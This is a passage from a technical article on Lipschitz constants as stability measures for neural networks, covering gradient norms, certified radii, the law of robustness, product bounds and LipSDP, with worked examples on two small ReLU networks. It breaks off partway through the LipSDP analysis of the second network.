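# Lipschitz constant bounds as a measure of neural network stability before deployment

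## The Lipschitz constant and the gradient norm

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. If a function has constant 3, an input change of 0.1 can change its output by at most 0.3, whatever the starting point. For a neural network, the input might be the pixels of an image or sensor readings, and the output a control signal or a score for each class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the constant as the network's worst-case gain, where "gain" is the signal engineer's word for amplification.

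Suppose an engineer has trained two networks for the same job. Once deployed, their inputs will be perturbed by noise, different lighting or a deliberate attack, and the engineer wants to prove beforehand which network's output will change less. Testing cannot prove this because, as Brau and colleagues point out, a set of known cases measures robustness on those cases and gives no guarantee about untested perturbations. A Lipschitz constant holds for every pair of inputs, tested or not.

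### Distances, norms and regions

Let f be a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers. For two different inputs x and y, form the ratio

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖

of output distance to input distance. The Lipschitz constant is the supremum of this ratio over all pairs, meaning the smallest number that no pair exceeds. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the length of a vector. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, allow one norm for the inputs and a different one for the outputs.

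The Lipschitz constant can depend heavily on the choice of norm. If a function adds up the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image, raising every pixel by 0.01 raises the output by 7.84. The ℓ∞ norm of the input change is the largest change to any one pixel, here 0.01, so the ratio of output change to input change is 784. The ℓ2 norm, or ordinary Euclidean length, is 0.28, which gives a ratio of 28. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 7.84, which gives a ratio of 1. These ratios are the function's Lipschitz constants under the three norms. The constant also depends on units, and storing pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides it by 255. Comparing two networks by their constants therefore requires the same norms and scaling for both.

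For a classifier, the constant describes the scores, which can satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Brau and colleagues note that the predicted label cannot strictly satisfy it unless the classifier gives every input the same label, because the label jumps from one class to another at the decision boundary.

The Lipschitz constant is global if x and y can be any possible inputs, and local if both must lie in a stated region. A local constant is never larger than the global one and may be far smaller. Some functions have only local constants. For example, x² gets steeper without limit, so it has no finite global constant, but its constant between −1 and 1 is 2. The attention layers inside transformers also have no finite global constant.

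Two very small networks illustrate the difference between global and local. Each takes one number and returns one number, and both use the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Network A: A(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(2x − 2)

Network B: B(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(−2x)

Network A outputs 0 for inputs below 0, rises with slope 2 between 0 and 1, and stays at 2 for inputs above 1. Network B outputs 2x for every input x. Both have a global Lipschitz constant of 2. On inputs from 1.5 to 2.5, however, network A always outputs 2, so its local constant is 0, while network B's output rises from 3 to 5 and its local constant is still 2.

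### Why the largest gradient norm gives the constant

The definition of the Lipschitz constant requires comparing all pairs of inputs. Calculus makes it possible to search over single points instead, which is much easier.

Suppose for now that f has a single output and a derivative everywhere. The gradient ∇f(x) lists the slopes of f at x, one for each input coordinate. Take two points x and y in a region and travel from x to y in a straight line, so that the position at time t is x + t(y − x), with t running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate ∇f(x + t(y − x)) · (y − x). Adding up the rate along the whole trip gives the total change:

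f(y) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + t(y − x)) · (y − x) dt.

The product inside the integral is at most the norm of the gradient times the norm of y − x. So if G is the largest gradient norm in the region, then |f(y) − f(x)| ≤ G ‖y − x‖, and the local constant is at most G.

The local constant is also at least G, the largest gradient norm in the region. At a point where the gradient norm equals G, or comes as close to G as desired, the ratio of output change to input change for a step in the steepest direction approaches the gradient norm as the step shrinks. No number below G can therefore bound that ratio throughout the region. The local constant thus equals G, so proving that the gradient norm stays below some value throughout a region also proves that the local constant stays below it.

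The same argument works for other norms, but we measure the gradient in the matching "dual" norm. If we measure input changes in the ℓ∞ norm, we measure the gradient in the ℓ1 norm. The pixel-adding function has a gradient of 784 ones, so its ℓ1 norm is 784, which matches the ratio above. When the network has several outputs, the Jacobian matrix replaces the gradient. It has one row of slopes per output, and its operator norm is the length of the largest vector it can produce from an input change of length 1.

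For example, the sigmoid activation function s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) has derivative s(1 − s), which peaks at 1/4 when z = 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/4. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) gives this value as a correction to earlier work that listed the constant as 1, which is a valid upper bound but four times the actual constant.

The region must contain the straight line from x to y, because the argument uses the gradient at every point on that line. Regions with this property for every pair of points are convex. Most regions that engineers would write down are balls or boxes, which are convex. The result can fail on other regions. For example, take network A on the inputs below 0 together with the inputs above 1, leaving out the ramp. The slope is zero at every point of that region, but the inputs −0.01 and 1.01 produce outputs 0 and 2, so the output changes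 about 1.96 times as much as the input. Luo states the convexity condition. Jordan and Dimakis state their theorem for any open region, but their proof integrates along the same straight line and so requires convexity too.

### Kinks

ReLU networks do not have a derivative everywhere. Network A, for example, has corners at 0 and 1. This hardly matters with a single input, because we can split the interval between two points at the corners and add up slope times length for each piece to get the change in output. Between 0.5 and 2.5, network A climbs at slope 2 for a distance of 0.5 and is flat for the remaining 1.5, so its output changes by 1.

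With many inputs the corners become creases, and a straight line can lie entirely along a crease, where the derivative does not exist at any point. To handle this case, Jordan and Dimakis start from Rademacher's theorem, by which a Lipschitz function has a derivative at almost every point, so points with a derivative lie arbitrarily close to any crease. They then show that the slope along the crease cannot exceed the largest slope in the same direction at points where the derivative exists.

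They state the result using Frank Clarke's generalized Jacobian. At a kink, this is the set of all weighted averages of the limits of the Jacobians at nearby points. For network A at x = 1, the nearby slopes are 2 and 0, so the generalized gradient is the interval from 0 to 2. The norm of a weighted average never exceeds the largest norm among the items averaged, so kinks cannot raise the maximum. On a convex region, the local Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is therefore the largest norm among its generalized Jacobians, for any choice of norms and any number of outputs.

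Software can still return a wrong slope at a kink. PyTorch, a library for training networks, sets the derivative of the ReLU at zero to 0. Jordan and Dimakis write the function x as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch computes 2 at x = 0. For network B, PyTorch computes a slope of 0 at x = 0 when the true slope is 2, because both ReLUs switch at that input and each contributes 0 to the computed slope. Jordan and Dimakis prove that almost every setting of a ReLU network's weights avoids such coincidences, and that the computed derivative then always belongs to the generalized Jacobian. Network A avoids this error because its corners are at different inputs.

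Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, call smoothness a "broad, vague, catch all term". Papers on Lipschitz constants often use "smooth" to mean that the slope is bounded, while in optimization it usually means that the gradient changes slowly from point to point. Network A is smooth in the first sense, with constant 2, but not in the second, because its gradient drops from 2 to 0 at a corner. The function x² is smooth only in the second sense, because its gradient changes at a steady rate but its slope has no bound. Work on optimization also typically treats the training loss as a function of the network's weights. The constant that bears on stability in use, which is the one Rosca and colleagues discuss, takes the trained weights as fixed and varies the input.

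### The constant, a ceiling on it and a guess at it

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that changes to an image too slight for a person to see could make a network misclassify it. They brought Lipschitz constants into the subject to explain this. A network is a chain of layers, so if each layer can amplify a change by at most some factor, the whole network can amplify it by at most the product of those factors. For AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, their factors were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4, which multiply to roughly 790,000.

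That figure is an upper bound, a number proven to be at least as large as the true constant, and the distinction matters for what it can explain. A ceiling of 790,000 leaves ample room for an invisible change to swing the scores, but it does not show that any such change exists. Szegedy and colleagues were careful on this point: large bounds do not establish that these "adversarial examples" occur, while small enough bounds rule them out. (Set against the gap between the two highest scores, an upper bound yields a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the predicted class.)

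A sampled estimate gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. It is the largest gradient norm found at a finite number of inputs, or the largest ratio of output distance to input distance found among a finite number of pairs. The true constant may be much larger if the steepest regions lie between the samples.

We can compute each quantity by hand for networks A and B. The first layer of network A maps x to the pair (2x, 2x − 2), which amplifies a change by √8 in the ℓ2 norm. The ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, and the final subtraction amplifies a change by at most √2. The product of these three factors is √8 · 1 · √2 = 4. The product for network B is also 4.

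| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| True constant, all inputs | 2 | 2 |
| Product of layer constants, all inputs | 4 | 4 |
| True local constant, inputs from 1.5 to 2.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Largest gradient norm at the inputs 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 | 0 | 2 |

The sampled value of zero for network A is exactly right for the range from 1.5 to 2.5, but it underestimates the global constant because the samples miss the ramp. The engineer cannot tell which case applies from the three sampled values alone.

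In real networks the gaps can be far wider. Jordan and Dimakis computed the exact local constant of small networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, each with three hidden layers of 20 units. The largest gradient norm over a random selection of points was 42% below the true value on average, and a bound from multiplying layer norms exceeded it by 213%. Exact computation took about 69 seconds on average for these networks and becomes intractable for large ones, so nobody has the true value for full-sized image classifiers. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports a computed bound of 2,510 for a trained copy of AlexNet and a largest sampled ratio of 0.00732, about 340,000 times smaller. For GoogleNet, a deeper classifier, the bound is 9.67 × 10¹² and the sampled ratio is 0.0484. The true constants lie between these values, but ranges this wide give little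 help in choosing between two networks.

Networks A and B have the same global Lipschitz constant and the same product bound, but a proof that A's slope is zero from 1.5 to 2.5 distinguishes them. This suggests that bounds over a limited input range may be more useful. The proof favours A for any system whose inputs stay in that range. If the inputs drift down to 0.5, A's output changes exactly as much as B's. Whether they will drift depends on the sensors and the surroundings, and can't be calculated from the weights.

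## What a small constant proves, and when smaller is better

Suppose the engineer has proved that the network's Lipschitz constant is at most L over a chosen range of inputs. If the network returns a number, such as a valve position, an input error within that range can change the output by at most L times the size of the error. For a classifier, we also have to compare L with the margin, the gap between the two highest scores.

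### Numerical outputs

An input error of size e changes the output of a network with Lipschitz constant L by at most L × e, so the output stays within a tolerance t of its error-free value if L is at most t/e.

A network might turn a pressure reading into a valve position, given as a percentage of full travel. If the sensor can be off by 0.5 bar and that error may move the valve by no more than 2 percentage points, then under the rule L can be at most 4 points per bar. A network with L = 3 passes, because the sensor error can move the valve by at most 1.5 points. With several sensors, e is the norm of the vector of their errors. Four sensors each off by 0.5 bar give a Euclidean error of 1 bar, which lowers the limit on L to 2 points per bar.

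The rule applies only if the true and measured readings both lie in the region where the bound holds. It also covers only a single pass through the network. In a feedback loop, where each output influences the next input, errors can build up over many passes.

A network that fails the rule may still be fine. Suppose the valve position rises steadily by 1 point over a pressure change of 0.01 bar and stays constant everywhere else. Then L is 100, but no sensor error can move the valve by more than 1 point. The Lipschitz constant measures the steepest slope in the region, not how far that slope extends.

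### The certified radius of a classifier

A classifier's answer changes only when another class's score exceeds that of the current top class, so we need to know how fast the gap between the two scores can close as the input changes. Let F(x) be the vector of scores at input x, m the margin between the top two scores, and δ a change to the input. The scores change by v = F(x + δ) − F(x), which has Euclidean length at most L‖δ‖, where L is the Lipschitz bound.

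For a given length of v, the gap shrinks most if the winner's score falls, one rival's score rises by the same amount and no other score moves. Each of the two scores then moves by ‖v‖/√2, so the gap shrinks by √2 ‖v‖. The remaining gap is at least

m − √2 L ‖δ‖,

which stays positive as long as

‖δ‖ < m / (√2 L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius, and *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves it by essentially this argument. If the top two scores are 6 and 2 and L is 10, the radius is 4/(10√2), or about 0.28. On a 28-by-28 image with pixels between 0 and 1, this covers raising every pixel by 0.01 or changing a single pixel by 0.28. The engineer computes L once and gets the margin from each prediction's scores, so certifying a prediction takes no more computation than one ordinary run of the network.

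The factor √2 is specific to the Euclidean norm. For inputs and scores measured in the ℓp norm, Brau and colleagues give the general form m / (2^(1/q) L), with 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the ℓ∞ norm the factor is 2, which Abuduweili and Liu (2024) also use in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*. In that norm the limit applies to each score separately, so the top score can fall by the full L‖δ‖ while a rival score rises by the same amount. For the ℓ1 norm the factor is 1, because the fall and the rise together can total at most L‖δ‖.

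If L is valid only over a limited region, the certificate can't extend beyond that region. For example, a bound that holds within 0.2 of x can certify a radius of at most 0.2, even if the formula gives 0.28.

The formula can also give a needlessly small radius. Adding 100 times the image's average brightness to every score changes neither the gaps between scores nor the predictions, but it may make L much larger. Bounding the slope of the gap between two scores, instead of the slope of the whole score vector, avoids this. Tsuzuku and colleagues partly did this in their experiments. They multiplied a bound for the network up to its last layer by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in that layer, so anything the two vectors have in common cancels.

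### When the smaller constant is the better choice

Both guarantees get stronger as L falls, which suggests choosing the network with the smallest constant. In *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) reason from a radius formula that training for a small constant should improve robustness. In *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) write that networks with smaller constants are "expected to be more robust". Abuduweili and Liu add an essential qualification by looking for the architecture with the smallest constant "under comparable accuracy levels".

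A fair comparison also requires that the two networks do the same task about equally well, and that we measure their constants with the same norms and input units, over the same region, and with outputs on the same scale. The network with the smaller constant then has, by definition, the smaller worst-case ratio of output change to input change. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can be wrong.

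A small Lipschitz constant does not prove that a network is accurate. A network that gives the same answer for every input has L = 0 and an infinite certified radius, but it is useless. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that constant functions become optimal under their own training method if the user demands a very large radius. Certified robust accuracy counts only correct answers, so a constant network would score 10% at every radius on a test set with ten equally common classes.

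A network with a small Lipschitz constant can't do some tasks accurately. Suppose a controller should return 1 at a pressure of 9.9 bar and 0 at 10.1 bar. Any function that does this has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1/0.2 = 5. A network with a constant of 1 can change its output by at most 0.2 between those two pressures, so it must be wrong by at least 0.4 at one of them.

Image classification may not require a steep function. Finlay and colleagues treated CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, as a function from images to labels and calculated its Lipschitz constant as 0.36. In theory, some function with that constant fits every label. The largest gradient norm they found was 13.70 in an ordinary trained network and 1.32 in a network trained to resist attacks and avoid steep gradients. Both networks misclassified roughly 4% of unperturbed test images, so the flatter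 one lost almost no accuracy in this case. Any accurate classifier still has a hard limit on its robustness. The certified radii of two images from different classes cannot add up to more than the distance between them, because otherwise some image in between would have to receive both labels.

**Norms and units.** An engineer comparing two networks has to use the same norm for both, and that norm has to suit the expected disturbance. The pixel-adding function from the previous section has a constant of 28 in the ℓ2 norm and 784 in the ℓ∞ norm. A function that multiplies a single pixel by 100 has a constant of 100 in both, so the sum looks more stable in the ℓ2 norm and less stable in the ℓ∞ norm. If the engineer expects the lighting to shift every pixel a little, the ℓ∞ ranking applies. If the likely fault is one badly wrong pixel, the single-pixel function is riskier when it reads that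 pixel.

A network's Lipschitz constant depends on the range of inputs considered. Network A's constant, for instance, is 2 over all inputs but 0 between 1.5 and 2.5. If one supplier quotes a bound for the narrow range and another quotes a bound for all inputs, the first bound may be smaller only because it covers fewer inputs.

**Output scale.** Doubling every score of a classifier doubles L and every margin but changes no decision. Because scores can be rescaled this way, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Price of Robustness* that the constant of the scores alone is not informative about a classifier. The certified radius stays the same under rescaling because it depends on the ratio of the margin to L, where the factor of 2 cancels.

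Here are two classifiers at the same input, with the Euclidean norm:

| | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant L | 10 | 2 |
| Margin m | 4 | 0.5 |
| Certified radius m/(√2 L) | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Margin after dividing all scores by L | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Network D has the smaller constant but also the smaller radius. Dividing each network's scores by its own L makes both constants 1, and the network with the larger margin then has the larger radius. A single input is weak evidence for choosing between the networks, so the engineer would compare the radii over a whole test set.

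The objection does not apply to the valve controller, because its task fixes the unit of its output. The objection is also somewhat weaker when another system reads a classifier's scores as confidence levels. Doubling the scores doesn't change which class scores highest, but it makes the probabilities computed from them more extreme.

In practice, the 10 and the 2 would usually be upper bounds, and one may be much looser than the other. If C's bound is exact and D's is ten times its true constant, that constant is 0.2, and the formula would give D a radius of 1.77. The engineer can then prove a larger radius for C even though D is more stable at this input.

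### What the guarantees leave open

A certified radius guarantees that a model's answer stays the same within that radius, not that the answer is right. Brau and colleagues note that if a model is confidently wrong at some input, the certificate only guarantees that it remains wrong throughout the neighbourhood. To certify correctness, we would need to know the true answer at the moment of use. They also distinguish robustness from provable robustness. A linear classifier is easy to certify exactly but may have tiny margins, while a network trained on heavily distorted images may be very hard to fool even when we have no way to prove it.

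As with AlexNet, a large upper bound does not prove that a network is unstable. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the gap for a small, ordinarily trained image classifier. The median certified radius was 0.012, but the median change that an attack needed to alter the prediction was 0.97, about 80 times as large. They split this gap into three factors. The largest was 39.9, the ratio of the upper bound to the steepest gradient they could find anywhere. Using one constant for all inputs instead of a local one added a factor of 1.13, and the remaining factor of 1.82 was the gap between the local estimate and the attack. Sampling may have missed steeper gradients, so the bound may have been less than 39.9 times too high, and the attack may have missed smaller perturbations that work.

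The most direct evidence that a network is unstable is a slightly changed input that receives a different label. A large gradient norm at the original input is also relevant, and Dirksen and colleagues describe it as the key step in theoretical proofs that adversarial examples exist. However, a large margin can still prevent small changes to that input from changing its label.

### The law of robustness

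Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant that depends on the size of the model. A model with about n adjustable parameters can generally fit n training examples, just as n unknowns are enough to solve n equations. To fit noisy examples while keeping the constant moderate, a model needs about n × d parameters, where d is the number of input coordinates.

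More precisely, let σ² be the noise level, meaning the average variance in the labels that the inputs cannot explain. With high probability over the choice of training data, every function in the class whose mean squared training error is below σ² by at least ε has a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

(ε/σ) √(nd/p),

leaving out fixed constants and logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves this floor.

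The theorem needs these assumptions:

- The labels contain noise. Without it, the true relationship might itself be smooth and a small model could learn it.
- The model fits the training data better than the noise level allows, so it must have memorized some of the noise. Dirksen and colleagues describe the result as requiring an exact fit, but Bubeck and Sellke's theorem also covers approximate fits below the noise level.
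- A small change to the parameters makes only a limited change to the function, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Under isoperimetry, a function with constant L rarely strays far from its average value. The chance of a deviation of t or more is at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for some constant c. Suitably scaled Gaussian data and uniform data on a sphere or cube both qualify.

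The labels also lie between −1 and 1, and the loss is squared error. Together, these conditions fix the output scale, so shrinking the scores does not avoid the theorem's conclusion.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1. If a function with constant L is chosen before seeing the data, isoperimetry implies that it takes one of the two values with probability below about exp(−d/L²). To match n coin flips, the function has to take that rare value on about half the inputs, which happens with probability around exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters amounts to roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This chance is negligible unless L² is at least about nd/p.

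This lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is close to the best possible. For points spread over a sphere, Bubeck and Sellke build a function by placing a smooth bump of the right height at each training example. The function fits every label with a moderate Lipschitz constant, and storing it takes n(d + 1) numbers for n examples in d dimensions. They also show that the bound still applies when a large network is trained and then compressed into a small one, unless the large network is exponentially big. The bound does not apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level, because the model then never fits the noise.

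The law gives engineers a reason to be suspicious of a small network that fits noisy data almost perfectly, because such a network must be steep somewhere. The law's lower bound applies to the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, so the constant near a particular input may still be low. A large network is not necessarily smooth. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which random features models stay non-robust however many parameters they have.

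It is less clear how far the law applies to real data. Bubeck and Sellke compared it with experiments by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached roughly 95% at 3 million. The law gives 1 to 10 million parameters if the images effectively have 15 to 150 dimensions, whereas one parameter per example would give about 60,000. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison "highly speculative". They had to guess the effective dimension and the noise level. The experiments also measured ℓ∞ attacks on test images, while the theorem concerns the ℓ2 constant and the training error.

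Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on parameter size for two-layer networks with ReLU-like activations, though its bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke had already shown that networks with three or more layers need some such limit. Peter obtains the same √(nd/p) rate for inputs from a stationary Markov chain, in which each input depends on the one before, and for inputs with a weaker form of concentration, given enough data relative to the number of parameters.

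Dropping the isoperimetry assumption altogether weakens the bound much more. For any distribution on a bounded region, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) obtain a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d) in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, where n is the number of examples and d is the dimension of the data. This bound does not depend on the number of parameters. With 60,000 examples and 784 pixels, n^(1/d) is 1.01, so the bound hardly grows with the data. With an effective dimension of 15, n^(1/d) is about 2.1.

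The law concerns training error, but a deployed network must work on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke called the law's connection to robust generalization (performance on unseen data under attack) a "fantastic open problem". Two papers from 2026 address parts of it.

von Berg and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which rescaling the scores cannot change. For a finite set of classifiers and isoperimetric inputs, they prove that a classifier with about as many parameters as examples must have a small average distance if it fits the data too well, and that a large distance again takes about nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, stability rose with network width and went along with test accuracy, while traditional measures based on the size of the weights were largely uninformative. This supports a link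 between stability and ordinary test accuracy. It does not settle how accurate such networks are under attack, and an average distance can be large even if some inputs lie very close to the boundary.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, address attacks directly, in theory only and for squared error. They consider perturbations of size up to ρ and study the robust generalization gap, the error under attack on new data minus the error under attack on the training data. If a function has constant L and a training error of T without attacks, they prove that the gap is at least

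σ² − (√T + Lρ)².

With σ² = 0.25, T = 0.16 and ρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.0475 when L = 0.5, and the bound falls to 0 when L = 1. The smaller constant has the larger guaranteed gap because a flatter function has lower error on the training data under attack, while noise keeps the expected error on new data at σ² or above for every function. The larger gap therefore doesn't count against small constants.

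More and colleagues use this gap to recover the n^(1/d) floor for the class of all functions with a given constant. When they consider only those with low error under attack, the floor also depends on ρ and, for a fixed ρ above zero, levels off as the number of examples grows. None of these floors involves the number of parameters, so they do not show that larger networks generalize better under attack.

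Their proof uses the fact that, for a function with constant L, an attack of size ρ can move each prediction by at most Lρ. This limits the training error under attack to (√T + Lρ)². The same calculation works for new data. For example, if the squared error on new, unperturbed inputs is 0.04, L is 1 and ρ is 0.1, the error under attack is at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. An engineer with a proven L can therefore use ordinary test error to bound the error under attack, provided that the test data resemble the data the network will receive in use. It remains open whether a small constant and a low training error together ensure a low test error.

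## Upper bounds that hold for every input

The guarantees on output error, certified radius and error under attack all need a proven upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. An engineer can compute this bound from the trained weights alone, and it holds for every input. The fastest method multiplies together one number from each layer. Slower methods also use the fact that the ReLU never decreases, and often give smaller bounds.

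### The product bound

A feedforward network alternates between two operations. It multiplies its current list of numbers by a weight matrix and adds a vector of biases, and then it applies an activation function to each number. Adding the same biases to two lists leaves the difference between them unchanged, so only the matrices and the activation functions can amplify a change. For activation functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, such as the ReLU and tanh, multiplying the layer constants therefore gives the product bound

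L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₖ‖,

where W₁ to Wₖ are the weight matrices. In the Euclidean norm, the operator norm ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, the most that W can stretch a vector. If a network adds the outputs of two branches, the bounds for the branches add too. A residual block, which outputs x + g(x), therefore has a bound of 1 plus the bound for g.

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, call this the "trivial bound". They prove that it is exact for one typical square weight matrix combined with one activation function. The bound becomes loose when a second matrix is added, because the change the first matrix amplifies most may not come out in the direction the second amplifies most.

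Power iteration finds the largest singular value of a matrix W, and Luo lists it as the estimation method for a single linear layer. The method starts with a random vector v of length 1, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round stretches the part of v that lies along the direction W amplifies most more than any other part, so v turns towards that direction and the length of Wv approaches the largest singular value.

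Suppose W triples the first coordinate and leaves the second alone. If the unit vector v starts with equal coordinates, the length of Wv is 2.236 at first, 2.984 after one round and 2.9998 after two, and the limit is 3. Power iteration only requires multiplying by W and its transpose, so it also works for convolutional layers, where writing out the full matrix would take a lot of memory.

These values approach 3 from below, so if the engineer stops early, the product of the estimates can fall slightly short of the real product bound and is then not guaranteed to be an upper bound. A full singular value decomposition avoids this problem, apart from rounding error. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, also avoids it because it is never smaller than the largest singular value, but it can be much larger.

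### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If a method could do this in polynomial time in every case, then every problem in NP could be solved in polynomial time, including thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems for which nobody has found a polynomial-time method.

We can show this with max-cut, an NP-hard problem. The task is to divide a set of linked points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. To turn this into a question about a network, we give the network one input per link and assign each link a direction. For each point, the network adds the inputs on the links that leave it, subtracts the inputs on the links that enter it, and takes the absolute value. It then outputs the sum of these absolute values. Since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z),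 this is a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

At a typical input, each absolute value has slope +1 or −1, which sorts the points into a plus group and a minus group. The gradient has one entry per link, which is 0 if the link's ends are in the same group and 2 or −2 if they are in different groups. If c links run between the groups, the gradient's Euclidean norm is 2√c. Some input produces the division with the most links between groups, so the Lipschitz constant is 2√c for the largest possible c, and computing it solves max-cut. For three points with a link between each pair, at most two links can run between the groups, so the constant is 2√2, or about 2.83. The number of ways to assign the signs grows from eight for three points to about 10³⁰ for 100 points.

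*Parameterized Complexity of Lp-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks with one hidden layer and positive output weights, which make the output a convex function of the input. It links the Lipschitz constants of these networks to a problem in geometry. Each hidden neuron adds a fixed vector to the gradient when it is on and nothing when it is off. If neurons could also be partly on, the possible sums of these vectors would form a flat-sided shape called a zonotope. The Lipschitz constant is the distance from the origin to the zonotope's farthest corner, measured in the dual norm.

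Parameterized complexity studies which features of a problem make it hard to solve, possibly including the number of inputs. With two inputs and no biases, n neurons divide the plane into at most 2n sectors, each with a single gradient, so checking them all is easy. The number of regions grows rapidly with the number of inputs.

Kuang and colleagues prove a further hardness result in an earlier version of their paper. They add two neurons to an existing ReLU network so that the second outputs zero unless some combination of hidden values falls below a threshold, and they connect that neuron to the output with a huge weight. The network behaves exactly as before unless some input brings the combination below the threshold, in which case the Lipschitz constant can be made arbitrarily large. Deciding whether such an input exists is NP-hard, because a ReLU network can imitate a logic circuit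 and the search for the input can encode any logic puzzle. So unless all NP problems have fast solutions, every fast method must give extremely loose bounds for some networks. This is a worst-case theorem and does not establish how often ordinary training produces such networks.

### LipSDP

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which replaces each activation function with an inequality that the function always satisfies. Any bound that follows from these inequalities also holds for the network. "SDP" stands for semidefinite programming, a kind of optimization described below.

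The gain comes from the activation functions never decreasing. Kuang and colleagues illustrate this with a difference of two neurons, such as σ(3x) − σ(2x). If we know only that the slope of σ lies between −1 and 1, the slope of the difference could reach 3 + 2 = 5. If σ never decreases and its slope is at most 1, the second term can only subtract from the slope of the first, so the slope of the difference lies between −2 and 3.

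Suppose a neuron's input changes by u and its output changes by v as a result. LipSDP assumes that v/u always lies between two fixed numbers, α and β, a condition called slope restriction. For the ReLU, these are 0 and 1. Fazlyab and colleagues also use 0 and 1 for the sigmoid, although its slope never exceeds 1/4 and setting β to 1/4 gives a smaller bound. Their definition requires α to be at least 0, which excludes GELU and Swish, two common activation functions that decrease slightly over some range of inputs.

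**Quadratic inequality.** If v/u lies between α and β, then (v − αu)(v − βu) ≤ 0. For the ReLU this becomes v(v − u) ≤ 0, or equivalently

uv − v² ≥ 0.

**Multipliers.** Each hidden neuron i has one such inequality. We multiply it by a number tᵢ ≥ 0, called a multiplier, and add up the results. The sum of tᵢ(uᵢvᵢ − vᵢ²) is then also at least 0. We can choose the multipliers freely, and some choices give tighter bounds than others.

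**Matrix inequality.** Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. If the input changes by δ, the hidden neurons' inputs change by u = W₁δ, their outputs change by some v, and the final output changes by W₂v. The biases cancel. Now suppose we can find a number ρ and multipliers such that

‖W₂v‖² + 2 Σ tᵢ(uᵢvᵢ − vᵢ²) ≤ ρ‖δ‖²

for every δ and every v. The sum is never negative for changes that the network can actually produce, so dropping it leaves ‖W₂v‖² ≤ ρ‖δ‖². The output therefore changes by at most √ρ times the input change, and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

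Both sides are quadratic in δ and v, so we can write the condition with a single matrix. Let T be the diagonal matrix with the multipliers on its diagonal. The condition holds exactly when the matrix

M = [ −ρI , W₁ᵀT ; TW₁ , W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T ]

has no positive eigenvalue, where the semicolon separates the upper blocks from the lower ones. Finding the smallest ρ that satisfies this is a semidefinite program. The entries of M depend linearly on ρ and the multipliers, which makes the problem convex, so a solver can find the best overall answer without getting stuck at a merely local one. Solvers stop within a small tolerance, so a careful engineer would check the eigenvalues of the final matrix separately.

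### LipSDP on networks A and B

Networks A and B both have a true Lipschitz constant of 2 and a product bound of 4. In network A, A(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(2x − 2), both neurons' inputs change by 2δ and the output changes by v₁ − v₂. With both multipliers set to 1, the left side of the LipSDP condition simplifies to

4δ² − (v₁ + v₂ − 2δ)²,

which is at most 4δ². So ρ = 4, and LipSDP gives a bound of 2, the exact constant.

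In network B, B(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(−2x), the second neuron's input changes by −2δ instead. The best multipliers are both 2, and the left side becomes

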